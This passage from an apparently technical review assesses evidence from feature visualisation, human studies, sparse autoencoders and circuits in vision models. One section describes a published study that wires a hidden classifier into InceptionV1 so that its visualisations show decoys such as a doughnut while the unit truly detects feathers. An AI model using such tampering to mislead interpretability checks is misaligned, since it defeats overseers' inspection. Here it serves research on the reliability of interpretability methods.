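A tuning curve covers only the properties that the experimenter decided to vary. For example, InceptionV1 has units that respond when fine texture on one side meets coarse or smooth texture on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* explains that these units often respond at the edge of an object, but also where texture changes without any edge. No set of single-frequency gratings would reveal them. Researchers have to notice this preference in synthesised images or photographs before they can design a test for it.

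A neuron can also respond to a combination of properties. One that responds only to red vertical stripes may look unresponsive in a test with grey stripes at all orientations and in another with plain red. Testing combinations quickly increases the number of images needed. Showing each of the 720 gratings in ten colours and at five levels of contrast would require 36,000 images.

The surroundings of a patch can also change the result. If a neuron compares a patch's brightness with that of its left neighbour, its response to uniform test images is zero at every brightness, even though the neuron measures only brightness. Varying one patch while keeping the others fixed would reveal the neuron's preference, and repeating this with several backgrounds would show how much that preference depends on the background.

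Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that gratings do not capture how their models process orientation in natural images. Altering photographs in a controlled way can narrow this gap. Cammarata and colleagues rotated natural images and recorded the responses of all the curve neurons. As one neuron's response fell, another's rose, much as with drawn curves. Rotation keeps the natural texture and colour, but it turns everything else in the picture along with the curve.

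Controlled patterns also do not show how often a unit responds to something else in ordinary use, which has to be measured with natural images. For neuron 379, Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the neuron's responses. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of its total response to photographs. The true share is probably higher, because many of the remaining images contained faint curves that he had overlooked.

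## Do the pictures show real features?

Showing that a unit carries a feature takes more than a clear picture. The picture should help people predict the unit's response to new images, and its meaning should stay the same when the method or image set changes. The unit should be a sensible one to examine, not an arbitrary mixture of features. The network should also use what the picture shows. Most of the evidence on these four points comes from convolutional networks or the last layers of ViTs, so it bears only indirectly on early ViT layers.

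### Predicting the response to new images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) directly tested whether people can predict what activates a unit. Participants saw example images that drive a unit of InceptionV1, a convolutional network, to very high or very low values. They then picked which of two new photographs activates the unit strongly. The main experiment had 10 participants, and a second one with 23 showed the same pattern of results.

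Natural examples helped people more than synthesised ones, and people gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with them. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than others. Natural examples were more helpful in most layers, including lower ones whose units respond to stripes, colours and textures.

This task favours natural examples, because the new photographs come from the same collection and often show the same scenes. If a unit responds to feathers, its top photographs show birds, and a participant can pick the new photograph with a bird without knowing that feathers matter.

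Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore tested whether people could identify what causes a unit's response. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates an InceptionV1 unit and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. The square lay where it reduced the response most in one copy and least in the other. They asked 323 crowd workers to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Synthesised images helped the workers no more than photographs did, even though such images are supposed to isolate what drives the unit.

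Only *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) applied the original task to ViTs. It compared nine models, including a supervised ViT-B and CLIP's ViT-B, with more than 1,900 participants and 84 randomly chosen units per model. The ViT units came from the feed-forward layers.

| Study | Networks | Correct with synthesised examples | With natural examples | With no examples |
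|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues | InceptionV1 | 82% | 92% | Near 50% |
| The same, one example image only | InceptionV1 | 65% | 73% | |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered squares | InceptionV1 | 67–68% | 67% | 60% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, nine models | Two ViTs, seven convolutional networks | Lower than natural; ViTs not tested | About 80% | |

Guessing gives 50 per cent in every row, but participants who saw no examples still scored 60 per cent in the test with covered squares, perhaps by assuming that the main object in the photograph matters. Participants who saw synthesised images scored only about 8 points higher.

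The 80 per cent for ViTs also overstates what people learned from the examples. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test for two of the nine models, replacing the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which contain almost no information about the unit. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0 per cent of trials for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32. They could use the weakly activating examples, which had not changed, to rule out the wrong answer.

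Colin and colleagues conclude that the order of the two models reverses, because ResNet-50's score of 83 per cent is 23 points above its new baseline, while the ViT's score of 80 per cent is 26 points above its own. But the reversal depends on subtracting the baselines. ResNet-50 could have gained at most 40 points above its baseline and the ViT 46.4, and each model achieved about 57 per cent of its possible gain. The control therefore removes the evidence that ResNet-50 is easier to interpret, but does not show that the ViT is easier.

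The nine-model study also tried a harder version of the task with ResNet-50 and CLIP's ResNet-50, both convolutional, drawing the new photographs from less extreme parts of the response range, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply with natural examples and close to chance with synthesised ones, so people evidently learn little about less extreme responses from examples of extreme ones. The units that people predicted best in the easy task were not reliably the ones they predicted best in the harder task.

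Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the task was unfair, since a different kind of content might cause moderate responses. They judged it fair because the distribution of responses had a single smooth peak. But even in a smooth distribution, the content can change gradually with response strength, for instance from stripes to grass, so polysemantic units could explain some of the drop.

In the nine-model study, participants' accuracy was lower for earlier layers of CLIP's ViT, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between depth and accuracy. In the supervised ViT, the correlation was 0.26 and not significant. The researchers suspect that training on very large collections makes later layers easier to interpret at the expense of early ones. The display may also have reduced accuracy, because participants saw whole photographs, which are a poor way to show what early units respond to.

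Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with a task that leaves nothing to eliminate. Participants saw a MACO image of a sparse-autoencoder entry, nine photographs that strongly activate it and a heatmap for each photograph. They then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the entry to respond. Let p be the share of pixels in the new photograph's heatmap with values no higher than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

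$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{2} + \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{2(1 - p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. Random clicks score $0.75 - p_\mu/2$ on average, where $p_\mu$ is the fraction of pixels below the average value, so they average 0.5 only if that fraction is half. For an entry with a small, sharp peak, $p_\mu$ might be 0.9, and random clicks would average 0.3. High scores for such entries are therefore further above chance than a comparison with 0.5 suggests.

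The median click score was 86% for the supervised ViT-B/16, about 80% for CLIP and DINOv3, and 71% for DINOv2 and SigLIP. When participants instead described entries in words, they were most confident about DINOv2's, although DINOv2 had the lowest click score. Feeling that one understands a picture is therefore poor evidence of understanding it.

All of these entries came from the end of the network, and participants saw synthesised and natural images together, so it's unclear from the study which helped. But the click test would suit early layers well, because a unit's activation map gives the right answer directly, without the need to estimate a heatmap.

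### Changing the method or the images

Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled the same convolutional units using two image collections and found that a unit's apparent meaning can change with the collection. The method also matters. In the nine-model study, units that were easy to predict from photographs were not generally the ones that were easy to predict from synthesised images, although the two kinds of predictability were moderately correlated in a few models.

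Ghiasi and colleagues' method for visualising ViT features depends heavily on adding strong noise to the image during the search. Zimmermann and colleagues decided against using the method because they consider this effectively a random search. When they removed or reduced the noise, the images became unintelligible. "Random search" seems too harsh, because gradients still direct every step and the noise also smooths the unit's response. But a pattern that appears only with one kind of noise needs confirmation from another method.

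Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed how far a synthesised image can depart from a unit's normal behaviour. They built a small circuit into InceptionV1 so that one unit responds to feathers in photographs, while its synthesised image shows a doughnut. Let F be the value of a feather unit and D that of a doughnut unit. A classifier E returns 1 for photographs and 0 for images from a search. The new unit computes

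$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and k is very large. For a photograph, E is 1, the first term vanishes and A equals F. During a search, E is 0, the second term vanishes and A equals D. The gradient then leads to a doughnut.

The trick works because images produced by a search are easy to recognise at every step, from the initial noise to the final picture. The classifier was right 99.49 per cent of the time. When Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer such a circuit, the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A variant made the units' synthesised images show the Mona Lisa.

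The researchers also made the search produce misleading pictures without using a classifier, in a middle layer of ResNet-50. Synthesised images drove units in that layer to much higher values than any photograph did, so they added a term that is zero across the range of values photographs produce and dominates above it. The search then produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units in the layer, and the network's accuracy did not change.

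Decoys are of little concern in a model from a trustworthy source, because ordinary training does not reward a network for detecting feature visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues accept that deliberate tampering will rarely be a plausible threat. But synthesised images may not represent a network's behaviour on photographs even if the network has not been tampered with, because the search that produces them can leave the range of natural responses without any decoy.

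Geirhos and colleagues tested this on an unmodified InceptionV1 by synthesising images for units in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known class. They compared the activations these images produce in every earlier layer with those produced by photographs. On their similarity scale, 1 is the level for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the level for photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the synthesised images scored close to 0, so a synthesised cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an aeroplane is.

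This is a serious problem for pictures of late units, but it doesn't apply directly to early ones. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a synthesised image may contain different low-level features from a photograph, but they object that the difference persists in layers that respond to parts of objects. A neuron in block 1 of a ViT has no such layers before it.

An equivalent check for that neuron would compare the vectors that enter its feed-forward layer. The synthesised image's vector should resemble those from the neuron's top-activating patches more than those from random patches. If it doesn't, the image activates the neuron through a combination of input values that photographs don't produce.

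VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, would probably do better on such a check, but partly because it is designed to match inner activations to those of reference photographs. This matching can also bring in irrelevant content. For example, grass behind a bird activates many channels without affecting a unit that responds to beaks. For inner units, VITAL therefore weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the target.

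No refinement of the search can remove a more basic limit. Geirhos and colleagues prove that the best and worst images for a unit, together with the two responses, do not guarantee even a rough prediction for other images. This holds for linear functions of more than one pixel, and therefore for patch-embedding filters. Two filters on two pixels, with values between 0 and 1, are enough to show it:

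$$f(x) = x_1 - 0.5\,x_2, \qquad g(x) = 0.5\,x_1 - x_2 + 0.5.$$

| Patch | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the best for both | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1), the worst for both | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (1, 1), white | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 0), black | 0 | 0.5 |

Searching for the images that give the maximum and minimum responses returns the same two images and the same two values for both filters. But the response to a white patch is closer to the maximum for f and closer to the minimum for g. Drawing the weights, (1, −0.5) for f and (0.5, −1) for g, shows that the filters differ, so the proof is not an argument against drawing filters.

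The theorem also establishes only that some function always exists for which the prediction fails, not how often predictions fail for trained units. The human studies measure that, and people did better than chance in the easy tasks. Geirhos and colleagues recommend synthesised images for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis. They add that other researchers have found ways to manipulate natural examples too.

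### Is one unit the right thing to look at?

A picture can describe a unit correctly and still not show a feature, because the unit may be polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Take three features in two channels:

$$a = (1,\ 0), \qquad b = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad c = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

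Neither channel represents a single feature. The second, for example, is positive for b and negative for c. The dot product of the vector with each feature's direction gives one score per feature. If only b is present, the scores are −0.5 for a, 1 for b and −0.5 for c. Setting negative scores to zero leaves only b, at the right strength. If a and b are both present, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the method still finds a and b, but at half strength. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once.

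This is the argument for using dictionary features, since a sparse autoencoder looks for directions like a, b and c. Crowding can make MLP neurons polysemantic too, even though they have a privileged basis. The blind ratings also support the argument somewhat, because people found dictionary entries easier to interpret than channels.

However, readable entries can appear even when an autoencoder is trained only on a network's responses to noise. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) fed 1.3 million images of random noise to a trained CLIP ViT-B/32 and trained an autoencoder with 49,152 entries on the responses at each layer. They then ran 50,000 ImageNet photographs through the network and, for a random sample of entries, looked at the 16 photographs that activated each entry most.

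An entry counted as pure if the class labels of its 16 photographs were similar in meaning, with an average cosine similarity above 0.75 between their CLIP text vectors. A large share of the entries passed. Some were also steerable, meaning that adding the entry's direction to the residual stream, at a strength found by trying several values, made the network assign the entry's label to all 32 unrelated photographs in a set.

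The result shows that an entry's top photographs can all show one kind of object even when no such object appeared in the autoencoder's training images. Coherent top photographs therefore can't establish that the autoencoder was trained on meaningful images, or that it has identified something present in its own data.

The result doesn't refute the claim that entries reflect what the ViT has learned. The noise went through a network already trained on 1.4 billion image-text pairs, and the network's weights shape its response to any input. Suresh and colleagues conclude that the network imposes learned structure on meaningless input. One could test whether learning matters by training the autoencoder on a ViT with random weights and applying the same scores.

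There may also be a simpler explanation for a direction having similar photographs at its end. If photographs of similar objects lie close together in a layer, many directions through that layer will show this pattern, including directions that the network never uses. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that in BERT, random directions gave coherent top sentences about as often as single units did. Comparing the entries trained on noise with random directions in the same CLIP layers would be the natural way to test this explanation.

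The purity score is also a poor fit for early layers. An entry for one shade of green might have a frog, a cucumber and a snooker table among its top photographs, and it would score poorly even though their shared colour is obvious. The score also averages each entry's response over all patches, which hides responses to small details.

When Suresh and colleagues retrained autoencoders on noise with different random starting values and settings, two dictionaries shared 35 per cent of their entries in the first three layers, 14 per cent in layers 5 and 6, and 25 per cent in deeper layers. They attribute the higher overlap in early layers to those layers being close to the raw input. Even there, about two thirds of the entries did not reappear. Dictionaries trained on photographs may be more stable, but a picture of a single early entry is more convincing if a second training run finds the same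 entry.

### Does the network use it?

A unit can respond reliably to green without affecting anything the network does later. To find out whether it has an effect, researchers have to change the unit and observe the result. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* did this with circuits, which are small sets of units that should account for a classification. The procedure picks the k most important units in the last layer, then works backwards, picking the k units in each earlier layer that most influence those already chosen. It then sets everything outside the circuit to its median value over the image collection.

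Faithfulness measures how much of the classification survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole network}) - m(\text{nothing})}.$$

Here m is the score for the correct class minus the average score over all classes. If m is 10 for the whole network, 2 with every unit at its median and 9 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (9 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 87.5 per cent. The study averaged faithfulness over different values of k and over 1,500 ImageNet photographs.

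| Model | Dictionary entries | Channels | Random entries | Random channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 94.1% | 61.4% | 30.2% | 24.9% |
| DINOv2 | 85.1% | 42.8% | 27.5% | 24.7% |
| CLIP | 82.3% | 32.4% | 27.0% | 25.0% |

Under the same procedure, a small set of dictionary entries therefore accounts for much more of the classification than a small set of channels does. Like the blind ratings, this comparison did not include MLP neurons.

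Part of the gap may come from sparsity. Only a few entries are active in each vector, so a circuit with 100 entries can contain most of the active ones, while a circuit with 100 channels leaves out 668 others that are rarely zero. A circuit can also include the part of the signal that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so readable entries may not account for all of the 94.1 per cent.

The score also depends on how well the procedure finds important units. The procedure estimates importance from gradients, which are noisy in ViTs. Correcting the gradients raised the faithfulness of the supervised ViT's channel circuits from 26.3 to 61.4 per cent without changing the network. A low score can therefore mean that the procedure chose the wrong channels.

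Removing a circuit and keeping the rest was a less discriminating test. In the supervised ViT, it cut the measured output by 99.6 per cent for circuits made of entries and 94.2 per cent for circuits made of channels, but removing random sets also cut it by 78.1 and 81.0 per cent. A large drop after ablation, which removes a unit's normal value, is therefore weak evidence unless ablating a random set of the same size causes a much smaller drop.

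These scores cover every layer, so they do not show how much the entries in blocks 1 to 3 contribute. The study's circuit for one photograph of a Granny Smith apple contains mainly green entries in L0 to L5, round shapes from L6 and an entry specific to this apple in L9. In another circuit, sharply localised position entries in L0 feed a broader one in L1, which contributes to an entry in L3 for the left side of an object. These are plausible accounts of how the network uses early colour and position entries, but each concerns a single circuit, and the links are gradient estimates.

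The study's clearest intervention on one entry was in a late layer. ImageNet photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and the supervised ViT relied on it. In seven classes with a known problem of this kind, the researchers used the circuit of one photograph to find the misleading entry and removed it. This made the network better at telling the object from what usually appears with it, raising the average AUC from 0.854 to 0.904. Overall accuracy fell only from 84.9 to 84.8 per cent.

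The position entries that Mannes and colleagues describe in early layers have comparable support, because swapping their values between patches lowered accuracy considerably. This shows that the network uses the information in those entries as a group, but not that it uses the information in early entries that respond to colours, lines or corners.

For an MLP neuron in an early block, the intervention is easy to specify. Replacing its value $h_j$ at a patch with its average $\bar{h}_j$ changes the token by

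$$(\bar{h}_j - h_j)\,w_j,$$

where $w_j$ is row j of $W_2$, the feed-forward layer's second matrix. If the neuron's pictures show green stripes, the replacement should affect the classification of photographs with green stripes more than that of others, and more than replacing a random neuron with equally large changes to the token. A weak effect would be harder to interpret, because other neurons in the same block may carry the same information.
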